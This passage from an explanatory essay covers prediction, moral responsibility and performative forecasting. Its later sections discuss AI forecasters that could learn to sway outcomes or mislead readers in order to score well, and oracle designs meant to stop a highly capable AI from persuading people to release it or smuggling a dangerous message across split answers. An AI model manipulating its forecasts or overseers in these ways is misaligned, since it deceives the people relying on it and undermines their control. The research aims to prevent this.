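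A researcher who can see the screen can predict exactly what Bob is about to do, as long as she doesn't tell him her prediction. Most people react less stubbornly than Bob, and there may be one or several forecasts that would still be correct after they saw them. A planner can also reveal its forecast through its actions. If the woman in the meeting example learned that the assistant had already booked a room for Tuesday, she might choose Thursday out of annoyance.

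*Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, a forum post, applies this to a very capable AI that shows you a formal proof of what you will do. You can ignore the proof and do something else, which would mean the proof was never correct, so the decision remains yours. Several commenters objected that an AI able to predict your response to anything could search for something to tell you that would produce a particular response. They are right that accurate prediction makes this kind of steering easier, but a forecast that the AI uses only to prepare doesn't take the decision away from anyone.

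### Whether forecasting people wrongs them

The moral objection to prediction draws on P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which distinguishes two attitudes towards other people. In the participant attitude, we respond to the goodwill or ill will in what they do, with gratitude, resentment, forgiveness or hurt feelings. In the objective attitude, we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We take the objective attitude towards very young children and people with severe mental illness, and occasionally towards ordinary adults, perhaps as a break from the strain of dealing with them. Strawson thought that nobody could maintain the objective attitude towards everyone, and that accepting determinism wouldn't give us a reason to try.

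Forecasting can look like part of the objective attitude. A planner that gives the woman a 60% chance of choosing Tuesday treats her choice much as it would treat rain. Berislav Marušić and Stephen White developed this concern in "How Can Beliefs Wrong?" (2018), arguing that the participant attitude affects how we should form beliefs about people, as well as how we feel about them. If a friend tells you what she intends to do, you can wrong her by treating her words merely as evidence about her behaviour, even if your belief is well supported.

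Legal philosophers have raised a similar objection to some evidence in court. Suppose a prosecutor argues that a man probably committed a burglary because men with his record often commit burglaries. David Wasserman objected in 1991 that such reasoning ignores a defendant's ability to act differently from his associates or from his own past, and so demeans him as an individual. Amit Pundik has argued more recently that the reasoning is also inconsistent, because a court can blame the man only if he acted freely, but inferring his act from a generalisation assumes that something other than his free choice determined it. This objection doesn't apply to statistics that aren't about free conduct, such as how often a type of brake fails.

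Pundik's argument assumes that free conduct is unpredictable. Compatibilists, who think that a choice can be free even if earlier causes determine it, reject this. Kant is often cited on the other side, but he rejects it too in a passage Rabinowicz quotes, which says that if we could predict a man's conduct as certainly as an eclipse, we could still say he was free. Many people nevertheless feel that a predictable choice can't be free, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes traces this intuition to the way people picture their own will, as something with no causes behind it. But predicting people from statistics doesn't require any view about causes. The car in the merging game estimated that drivers go half the time without assuming anything about why. Such counts do help predict new cases, and insurers depend on this. That would be a reply to Pundik if he objected that other people's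 free choices are no evidence about this man's.

Courts may still have good reasons to exclude this kind of evidence. A conviction blames someone for a particular act, so it is fair to demand evidence about that act. This reason doesn't apply to an assistant that books a room for Tuesday, because the booking doesn't blame anyone.

Hieronymi's examples show why reliable character doesn't make people less free. Someone can be certain that she will marry her partner, for the same reasons that her best friend is certain of it. The outcome still depends on her decision, which is easy to predict because she knows what she cares about. Hieronymi contrasts this with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness whatever the person does, so the outcome is uncertain but not up to them. If the woman in the meeting example always avoids Thursdays because she takes her daughter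 swimming, she is predictable in the same way as the woman who will marry, and sometimes forgetting the swimming wouldn't make her any freer.

But people can also be predictable because somebody controls them. In another of Hieronymi's examples, a student volunteers for a psychology experiment, and scientists put a chip in his brain that lets them control his thoughts. They can predict that he will go for a walk at lunchtime because they will make him decide to. His best friend might make the same prediction because the student likes walking. The predictions could be equally accurate, so we can't tell from their accuracy whether his choice is free or whether anyone has wronged him.

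### Predicting from reasons and predicting around them

The friend predicts the walk from what the student enjoys, and would change her prediction if it started to rain. The scientists rely on a cause that bypasses his judgement, so rain wouldn't change their forecast unless they changed their plan. Statistics needn't involve his judgement either. If 60% of students walk at lunchtime, someone could give him a 60% chance without knowing anything else about him. A useful test is whether the forecast would change if the person gained a good reason to choose differently. The influence diagrams in the previous section pass this test, but a table of how often drivers yield does not.

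Predicting a person's choice from her reasons comes closer to the participant attitude than predicting it from statistics, because it treats her as someone who makes up her own mind. It can still be disrespectful, as the leading car in the merging game shows, and some harder cases show that predicting from statistics isn't always disrespectful.

Suppose a friend promises to help you move house on Saturday, and you know that people break about 15% of such promises. If you tell her you are 85% confident in her, she may well be hurt, because you have treated her promise as if anyone could have made it. Marušić and White can explain that reaction. But if she had promised to drive you to hospital for an operation, it would be sensible to have a taxi number ready in case her car broke down, and she could hardly object to that.

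A person's past behavior can justify a less trusting prediction. Hieronymi discusses Stephen White's example of Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. A friend who knows this can reasonably keep her secrets to herself. Pierre is less free to rely on the same prediction, because whether he keeps a secret is up to him and not to her. He reasons that he will reveal a secret sooner or later, so he may as well do it now and impress the popular crowd. White objects that Pierre is using his own weakness as an opportunity, but he doesn't object if Pierre reveals the secret now to prevent the greater harm of revealing it later. In *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), White argues more generally that people may use predictions about themselves when they deliberate, but that the standards they would meet if they were stronger-willed still carry some weight.

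It can be respectful to predict an addict's behavior from causes that bypass his reasons. He may sincerely want to stay clean while his sister expects him to give in to the craving. He might agree with her and ask her to look after his bank card, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. Hieronymi sees planning around one's own future decisions as a sign of ordinary weakness of will, because the person can't count on himself, but she thinks it is often the best strategy available. It would be worse if the sister kept telling him that he is bound to relapse. He might start to treat the matter as settled, pretending that a prediction can take the place of a decision, which Sartre called bad faith. She can keep the card and still talk to him as someone who might succeed.

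A lender predicting whether an applicant will default usually doesn't know him. Suppose it earns 100 on each loan that a customer repays and loses 600 on each default. It loses money on average if the chance of default is above one in seven. If 20% of people with the applicant's age, address and job default, the lender will turn them all down, although 80% would have repaid. The applicant can fairly complain that he was refused because of what other people did. His complaint is only partly about free choice, because many people default after losing a job or falling ill, and predicting that someone will fall ill isn't a judgement of their character. The lender could let him submit evidence about his own circumstances, which would make the forecast more about him. But to predict from his reasons, it would need to know a great deal about his life and what he cares about, and he might prefer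 that it relied on the statistics.

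## Responsibility for outcomes that pass through someone else's choice

A lender that turns down likely defaulters is protecting its own money. The problem is different when the predicted choice would wrongfully harm a third person and the planner's own action would help make it possible. Suppose a shopkeeper sells bolt cutters to a man who will probably use them for a burglary. The burglary happens only if she sells them and he then decides to break in. Lawyers and moral philosophers disagree about how responsible she is for it.

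### A free act that breaks the chain

A man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the supplier hadn't caused the death, because an informed adult of sound mind had decided to inject. The judges drew on a principle from *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. If a second person's act is "free, deliberate and informed", and the two people aren't acting together, it normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility for what follows. Lawyers say that such an act breaks the chain of causation.

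The principle applies even when a free act is easy to predict. Glanville Williams, an English lawyer who defended it in 1989, accepted that human behaviour has causes and that researchers can study them. He meant the principle as a rule about who answers for a harm. Legally, the supplier would not have caused the death even if he had been certain that the man would inject.

The wording allows exceptions. An act isn't free if the first person forced it. When a woman jumped from a moving car to escape a man's sexual advances, the court held him responsible for her injuries. An act isn't informed if the first person lied about its effects, for example by passing off poisoned tea as ordinary tea. Courts also make an exception for people who have a duty to guard against what others might do. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper,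 and a thief took some jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the decorator had to pay because he had a duty to guard against theft.

Even with these exceptions, the principle fits the decided cases badly, as du Bois-Pedain argues in *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021). The man who injected himself was an addict craving heroin, a stock example of unfree choice in philosophy. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her former lover and left him in constant pain. He later asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors confirmed that he was of sound mind and had considered his request carefully. His choice looks free, deliberate and informed, yet the Court of Appeal told the trial judge to let the jury decide whether his suicide had been foreseeable. The jury convicted her only of causing the original injuries. In *Field*, a man who stood to inherit from his victim plied him with whisky in the hope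 of killing him. The court upheld the conviction because the victim, though he knew what he was drinking, didn't know why his companion was pouring it. Du Bois-Pedain concludes that judges weigh several things, including what the first person intended and could foresee.

Ordinary judgement seems to follow something like the principle. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers finds support in experimental psychology for the importance Hart and Honoré gave to choice. The principle's justification is less clear. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish thought the idea was ingrained in how we see the world but admitted its origin was "a bit mysterious".

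One explanation is that an extra decision makes the harm less likely. If the sale raises the chance of a burglary by 30 percentage points, and one burglary in ten injures somebody, the shopkeeper adds 3 points to the risk of injury and the burglar adds 10. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, accepts this as part of the explanation, but also argues that if the shopkeeper was wrong to take the risk, the burglar wrongs her as well as the householder. He wrongs her by using her sale for a purpose she rejects and so making her accountable for the result. This additional wrong makes his conduct worse than hers without making hers any less wrong.

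### Whether one person's guilt reduces another's

Michael Zimmerman criticised principles like Hart and Honoré's in "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985). He denied that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided among the people involved, an assumption that makes such principles tempting. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither is only half responsible. In the same way, the shopkeeper's responsibility depends on what she did and what she could foresee, and the burglar's guilt doesn't reduce it.

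Blomberg (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action*, develops this view with two cases in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In the first, Stringer shoots at Mouzone, with an 80% chance of killing him. In the second, he truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar freely does so. A court would convict Stringer of murder in the first case and let him go in the second, but Blomberg thinks he is equally to blame in both. Most people would blame Stringer for the killing if he had lied to Omar, and he could foresee it just as well when he told the truth. Blomberg allows that there may be good reasons for the law to treat the cases differently, since a court has to work out afterwards what Stringer foresaw.

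One objection is that Omar, unlike a bullet, might change his mind. He might go home if he saw a police car outside Mouzone's house, for example. Some philosophers argue that this makes Stringer's control over the killing too fragile for him to be fully responsible. Blomberg replies with a case from Alfred Mele, in which a supremely intelligent being called Diana assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom. She knows that it will grow into a man who, thirty years later, will decide after careful thought to do what she wants. Suppose she wants him to kill someone. A tiny change in the world could have prevented the killing, but she knew that no such change would happen, so the fragility of her plan doesn't excuse her. If that is right, a planner with better forecasts has less of an excuse when it relies on other people's choices.

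The argument counts less against the shopkeeper, because she doesn't intend the burglary, whereas Stringer and Diana intend the killings. On Blomberg's view, someone who is merely reckless about a harm is less to blame than someone who intends it, whether or not the harm passes through another person's choice.

### Jim and the captive villagers

The philosopher Bernard Williams asked whether we must prevent whatever wrongs we can foresee. In his example, from Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), a traveller called Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers have tied up twenty villagers. The soldiers' captain has picked the villagers at random and is about to have them killed as a warning to protesters. He offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one of them. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro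 will kill all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept.

Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure results by how well people's lives go. Utilitarians think Jim should shoot, because one death is better than twenty. Williams objected to a doctrine behind this answer, which he called negative responsibility. It holds that Jim is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself, so if he refuses, the twenty deaths are his responsibility. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) summarises the complaint as being that the doctrine makes us responsible for things other people do.

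Williams thought this missed an important point, that the killings are Pedro's and the captain's project, not Jim's. A project, in his sense, is an aim or commitment that matters to someone, such as Jim's refusal to kill. If Jim treats other people's projects simply as inputs to his calculation, anyone willing to do something terrible can change what he has to do, and Jim's own commitments count only as one more item in the total. Williams thought nobody could live like that and keep their integrity, by which he meant acting from the commitments that make their life their own.

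A consequentialist can reply that the nineteen villagers have projects too, and will lose them if Jim refuses. The consequentialist can also separate what Jim should do from who deserves the blame. If Jim refused, Pedro and the captain would be murderers, but the villagers would still be dead. Jim's horror at shooting someone also makes sense, because we are all safer if people feel that way about killing.

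Williams was inclined to think that Jim should shoot, but he objected to the idea that this was obvious and that Jim had only the numbers to consider. His other example is harder for consequentialists. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and do more harm. A consequentialist has to tell George to take the job, even though by refusing George would at most allow someone else to do work he thinks is wrong.

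### Professor Procrastinate

So far the predicted wrongs have been other people's, but a person can also predict that she will fail to do her own part. The usual example comes from Holly Smith. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made it central to the debate in 1986. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on the paper he will present at job interviews. If she agrees and writes the comments, he will get a first-rate job. If she declines, he will ask someone less helpful and get a second-rate job. If she agrees and doesn't write them, he will get no job. She can write them, but if she agrees, she will freely put it off until it's too late.

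Actualists say that she should decline, because what would actually happen if she declined is better than what would happen if she agreed. Possibilists say that she should agree, because that is part of the best course of action she could take. The actualist answer seems too lenient, since she escapes a duty only because she is unreliable. But if she follows the possibilist answer, the student will end up without a job. Jackson and Pargetter tried to accommodate both thoughts by saying that she ought to agree and write the comments, but that it doesn't follow that she ought to agree. Most logicians who study obligation would say that it does follow.

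A third group looks at what the professor can ensure by deciding now. If firmly deciding today would get her to write the comments, she can't treat her failure to write them as a fact to plan around. If no decision today would get her to write them next week, she should treat her future self much as she would treat another person.

If the student is choosing whom to ask and knows that Procrastinate won't write the comments, actualists and possibilists agree that he should ask someone else. The best outcome still requires her to write them, but whether she does isn't up to him. Possibilists also think that a friend who knows she won't write the comments, whatever he says, should advise her to decline, even though they think she is obliged to agree.

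The difference between one's own failures and other people's matters most when the stakes are high. In a variant from the Encyclopedia, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could refrain on both days. Actualists have to say that he should kill the one. Possibilists say that he should kill nobody, since he can prevent tomorrow's deaths by choosing not to kill. Jim's case also weighs one killing against many, but a possibilist who is also a consequentialist tells Jim to shoot a villager, because Jim has no other way to stop Pedro from shooting.

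### The kidnapper's argument

Professor Procrastinate might tell the student, "I won't write the comments, so I shouldn't agree." Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, shows what is odd about using one's own future choice in this way. His example is an argument for paying a ransom:

1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper won't return this child unless the parents pay him.
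3. So the parents should pay him.

A police officer could give the parents this argument, and it might be good advice, leaving aside the risk of encouraging more kidnappings. The premises are just as true when the kidnapper gives it, but he makes the second premise true himself, so the parents can ask him to justify doing so, and he can't. The parents have to plan around his demand as a fact, but he decided to make it and could drop it.

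Cohen was really interested in an argument about taxes. When the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40% in 1988, supporters argued that talented people would then produce more, which would help the poor. An economist can offer that as a forecast. But if a rich executive says it to a poor person, she can ask him why he would work less at 60%. Cohen thinks the executive has no good answer unless he claims to deserve the money or to have a right to it. People who refuse to answer such questions ask others to predict their behaviour without expecting them to justify it, as if they were Martians. That comes close to inviting Strawson's objective attitude.

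Giving in to such people can still be sensible. *Justice for we but not for me* (2009), a blog post about Cohen's argument, points out that paying a kidnapper may be prudent, but this doesn't make the payment just. A person may also cite a failure that he really can't prevent. Cohen doubted that high earners were unable, rather than just unwilling, to work as hard at the higher tax rate, though he accepted Samuel Scheffler's criticism that he hadn't proved they could.

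Cohen also noticed that a kidnapper can help the parents by stating his terms, because otherwise they might not know how to get their child back. Procrastinate likewise helps the student by warning him that she won't write the comments. But if he asks why she won't write them, repeating that she won't doesn't answer his question.

### Selling the bolt cutters

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the customer will commit a burglary if he gets the bolt cutters, and no chance otherwise. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, the shopkeeper doesn't cause the burglary by selling them, because his decision is free and informed. She might still be guilty as an accomplice if she knows what he plans, and the conclusion would change if she had a duty to screen buyers, as gun dealers often do by law. Zimmerman's criticism supports holding her responsible, because she foresees a probable burglary and contributes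 to it, and the burglar's guilt doesn't reduce hers.

A consequentialist judges refusing by what it would achieve. If the customer would find another seller 40% of the time, refusing lowers the chance of a burglary from 70% to 28%, which is easily worth a lost sale. If the shop next door is certain to sell him a pair, refusing achieves nothing and she may as well make the sale. This is George's situation again. But on Williams's view, she can refuse because she wants no part in a burglary, whatever the shop next door does.

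Actualists and possibilists don't disagree here, because the predicted wrong is the customer's. Cohen's argument becomes relevant if the customer tells the seller that without bolt cutters he will use a crowbar and wreck the householder's door. If she believes him, selling might reduce the damage, and a consequentialist would count that in favour of the sale. But the customer can't use the reduced damage to justify his request, since he could leave the door alone.

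### Withholding a test result

Suppose a doctor finds a small growth on a patient's scan. Left alone, it has a 1% chance of killing him. Regular check-ups would cut that to 0.2%, while an operation has a 5% chance of killing him. If she tells him about the growth, she expects a 70% chance that he will insist on the operation and a 30% chance that he will have the check-ups. His risk of death is then about 3.6% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 0.2%), compared with 1% if she says nothing.

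A consequentialist who looks only at these figures would keep quiet. Hart and Honoré's principle favours telling him, because an informed choice to have the operation would be his own and could relieve her of responsibility. If she hides the result and the growth kills him, he has made no such choice, and she had a duty to tell him. Williams's view also supports telling him, because what he does with the truth is his project, and she doesn't have to lie to prevent it. Zimmerman's criticism makes both options harder to defend, since she foresees a risk of death either way.

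Telling the patient is easier to defend than selling the bolt cutters, mainly because the patient would be risking harm to himself, while the burglar harms someone else. Stringer's case confirms this. If he had wanted to prevent a murder, he would have had a good reason not to tell Omar the truth, even though Omar's choice would have been as free and informed as the patient's.

Actualists and possibilists can also disagree about the doctor's own behaviour. Suppose an hour spent explaining the figures would reduce the chance that the patient insists on the operation to 10%. His risk of death would then be about 0.7%, lower than if she said nothing. But she is busy, and she knows that if she tells him, she will spend only two minutes on it and leave. Possibilists say she should tell him, because telling him and explaining it properly is the best thing she can do. Actualists say she should keep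 quiet, because she won't explain it properly. Cohen's argument doesn't settle which of them is right, but it does imply that she can't justify her silence to the patient by saying he would have misunderstood, when he would have misunderstood only because she wasn't going to stay and explain.

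## Forecasts that change the choices they forecast

The doctor who expected her patient to insist on an operation could keep that forecast to herself, but when an economist publishes a forecast of the wheat price, farmers who read it may plant more or less wheat, which changes the price. Believing the forecast can make it wrong, which is MacKay's problem on a larger scale. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made correct public forecasts of the economy impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can stay correct after people react to it, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about elections that year.

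### When a public forecast can still be right

Suppose farmers plant more wheat when the forecast price is higher, so that a forecast of P leads to an actual price of 9 − 0.5P. A forecast of 8 leads to a price of 5, and a forecast of 2 leads to a price of 8. But a forecast of 6 leads to a price of 6, so the economist can publish 6 and be right. A forecast that is still correct after people react to it is called a fixed point.

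The general argument is easiest to follow for a single event. Let f(p) be the chance that the event happens after a public forecast of p.

1. f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1, because both are probabilities.
2. So f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1.
3. If f has no jumps, f(p) − p must equal 0 somewhere along the way, and there the forecast is correct.

Both 1954 papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to forecasts of several quantities at once.

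Step 3 fails for Askell's rebel Bob, who does something only if the machine shows him a probability below 50%. His probability of acting, f, drops from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5, so it never equals the forecast p. Large groups are easier to forecast, because a small change in the forecast changes few people's choices. If each of 1,000 voters switches sides at a different forecast, the vote share moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so some forecast will be wrong by at most 0.1 points.

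The economist also can't learn from the proof which forecast is correct. If she publishes a new forecast each year equal to last year's price, she gets 8, 5, 6.5, 5.75 and so on, approaching 6. This works because f has a slope between −1 and 1, and only if farmers keep reacting in the same way. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist at all, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, described the original result modestly, as showing that "conceptually" at least one correct forecast exists in most cases where forecasts defeat themselves.

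### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when companies and hospitals began acting on their models' predictions. A prediction is performative if publishing or using it changes the chance of what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples. In the first, a hospital's model predicts that a patient will soon have to come back, so staff arrange extra care and he doesn't. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and she dies.

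Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, defined two standards for a model in this position. Write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that the world produces once people use the model, and ℓ for the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a piece of data z. A model is performatively optimal if its θ minimises

E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

It is performatively stable if its settings θ* minimise

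E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z always drawn from D(θ*).

Retraining a stable model on the data it produced gives the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest loss any model could achieve once the world has reacted to it, so its loss is never higher than a stable model's. When the model's only output is a probability and the loss rewards honest forecasts, the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points.

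In terms of the merging game, an optimal model is like a Stackelberg leader and a stable model is like a player in a Nash equilibrium. Most later research has looked for stable models, partly because finding optimal ones requires much stricter conditions, as *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) notes.

A stable prediction can still do harm. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, describes a stable predictor as one that nobody can show to be suboptimal using the data it induces. If doctors always withdraw treatment from patients who the model predicts will die, the hospital's records will confirm its predictions, even for patients whom treatment would have saved.

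### Scores that reward influence

Forecasters are often judged by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected loss of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is and is largest when q is 0.5. If the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster does best by reporting q, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If the forecast does affect q, she can also lower her loss by making the event more predictable.

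Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of the chance that the town's bookshop will close within a year. If the forecast is below 0.5, suppliers keep giving the shop credit and the chance of closure is 0.1. If it is 0.5 or higher, they stop and the chance is 0.9. The newspaper also forecasts whether a vote to build a bridge will pass. Voters like to be on the winning side, so after a forecast of p, the chance that the vote passes is 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5).

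| Event | Forecast | True chance afterwards | Forecaster's error, squared | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop closes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shop closes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Bridge vote passes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bridge vote passes | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Bridge vote passes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

For the bookshop, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both fixed points with the same loss, so they score equally well, although the shop's survival depends on which is issued. If the higher forecast made the true chance of closure 0.95 instead of 0.9, a forecast of 0.95 would have a loss of about 0.05 and would score better than the forecast that would probably keep the shop open.

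For the bridge, the only fixed point is 0.5. The newspaper would score much better by reporting 0 or 1. Either forecast would be false, but it would make the vote easier to predict. If the slope is a instead of 0.8, the loss is 0.25 + (1 − 2a)(p − 0.5)², so extreme forecasts score better than the fixed point whenever a is above one half.

Weaker influence still distorts the forecast if the fixed point is not 0.5. Suppose the true chance is 0.3 + 0.2(p − 0.3), where p is the forecast. The honest forecast is 0.3, but the loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.23, which makes the true chance about 0.29. The forecaster gives up some accuracy to make the event slightly less likely.

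Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that cases like this are normal. If reactions vary smoothly and are drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions a forecast strictly between the extremes is almost never both a fixed point and the best-scoring report. Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general, because for any rule under which honesty is the unique best policy when forecasts have no influence, there is a reaction whose only fixed point scores worse than some other forecast.

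With only two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a designer can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the true probability as she likes. But that rule must penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and an AI trained on such a rule might forecast badly near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In the team's simulations with five outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the true probabilities, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of five numbers.

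The researchers' alternative is to hold the true chance fixed while choosing the forecast, then update the chance and repeat. This leads to a fixed point, but which one depends on the starting forecast. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts the chance of a bank run, and the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated revision lowers a forecast of 0.5 to 0.1 and raises a forecast of 0.7 to 0.9, so an arbitrary first guess can determine whether the bank survives.

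An AI trained only to match old records has no direct incentive to influence anything. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways the incentive could still arise. The model might learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Competition between models could also create the incentive, if customers keep whichever model has been most accurate and some of that accuracy comes from influence.

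### Oracles that nobody reads, or that can say very little

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs meant to be safe even if the oracle is extremely intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it.

The counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. Its expected reward therefore depends only on the cases where its answer can't influence people, so it does best by predicting what would happen in those cases. Holtman's counterfactual planners also choose their actions using a model of a world known to differ from the real one.

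The counterfactual oracle resembles the predicting planner in the meeting example, except that its baseline is silence rather than the neutral message. Suppose that without any forecast the bookshop's suppliers are uneasy and the chance of closure is 0.3. The oracle then forecasts 0.3, but when the newspaper prints this, the suppliers relax and the chance falls to 0.1. The forecast is correct for the case without a forecast but too high for the situation readers are in.

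Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same error with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. After a public forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a public forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. For that company, a public forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

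In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, because anyone who reads the answer knows that assumption is false. The design also needs questions whose answers a machine can check without human help. If doctors want to know whether a treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. If they respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first oracle's answer may reflect the second one's influence.

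The low-bandwidth oracle may only choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". The short list makes it hard to write a persuasive message, but answers can still be self-fulfilling because people read them before the designers reward the oracle. If someone asks whether the bookshop will close, a "yes" could be enough to close it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. They also warn against splitting a long answer between oracles. If designers trust messages of up to 5 bits and ask two oracles for 5 bits each, the halves could combine into a dangerous 10-bit message, unless the designers can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

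### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecast usually changes the world by influencing what its reader does, so the reader can ask for a separate forecast for each action they might take. For example, a supplier could ask how likely a bookshop is to close if he extends it credit, and how likely if he refuses. Once his action is fixed, the forecast can't affect the outcome by changing what he does.

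A reader who uses forecasts to choose an action can score only the forecast for the action he takes. Hudson retells an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which one plan succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the reader picks whichever looks more promising. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the reader picks the better plan and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she falsely puts the better plan at 0.2 but reports the other accurately, the reader picks the worse plan and her expected loss is only about 0.19. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single forecaster reliable enough for the reader to always pick the best plan.

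Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each by how much better it does than the others. If the reader chooses a more predictable plan, every forecaster's loss falls by the same amount, so the gain cancels out. Suppose there are two forecasters and the reader goes by the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one dishonestly puts the better plan at 0.2 and the other honestly puts it at 0.5, the reader picks that plan. The dishonest forecaster's loss is 0.34 and the honest one's is 0.25, so lying puts it 0.09 behind. If both lie, the reader picks the worse plan and they tie, but either could get 0.09 ahead by telling the truth about the better plan. Hudson proved that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, all actions alike and all forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can give the reader honest forecasts for the best action.

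Hudson tested this in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could exploit a forecast's effect on the reader's choice. With ordinary training, models became more accurate about the actions the reader took but less accurate about actions in general, and the reader's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the reader's results kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also removed much of the manipulation from models that had already learned it.

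The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. The guarantee of honesty covers only the action taken, and forecasts for the other actions can be wrong unless the reader is willing to choose partly at random. The list of actions also has to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. A forecaster could still push him towards a cheap meal by predicting that he won't enjoy his lunch. Public forecasts are harder still, because if thirty suppliers read the newspaper, an "action" would have to specify what all thirty do.

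### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept that people will read forecasts, but try to design a forecaster that has no preference about what happens as a result. Their design, Scientist AI, separates a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a Scaffold, ordinary code that selects which estimates to release. The Predictor learns from a fixed collection of statements. Most are recorded as claims by a particular source, so the Predictor has to infer whether a claim is true instead of simply learning to repeat it.

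The Predictor treats a released forecast as an intervention in Pearl's sense. For the bookshop, the Scaffold can ask for

Q(closure | do(release = 0.9)),

the Predictor's estimate of the chance of closure if someone set the published forecast to 0.9. Ordinary conditioning would mislead it here, because a published 0.9 would normally be evidence that the shop's accounts were bad. The Predictor answers 0.9 to this question and 0.1 to the question about releasing 0.1. Each question has a single answer, so training never involves a choice between fixed points.

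The choice arises when the Scaffold has to publish something. It looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(closure | do(release = q)),

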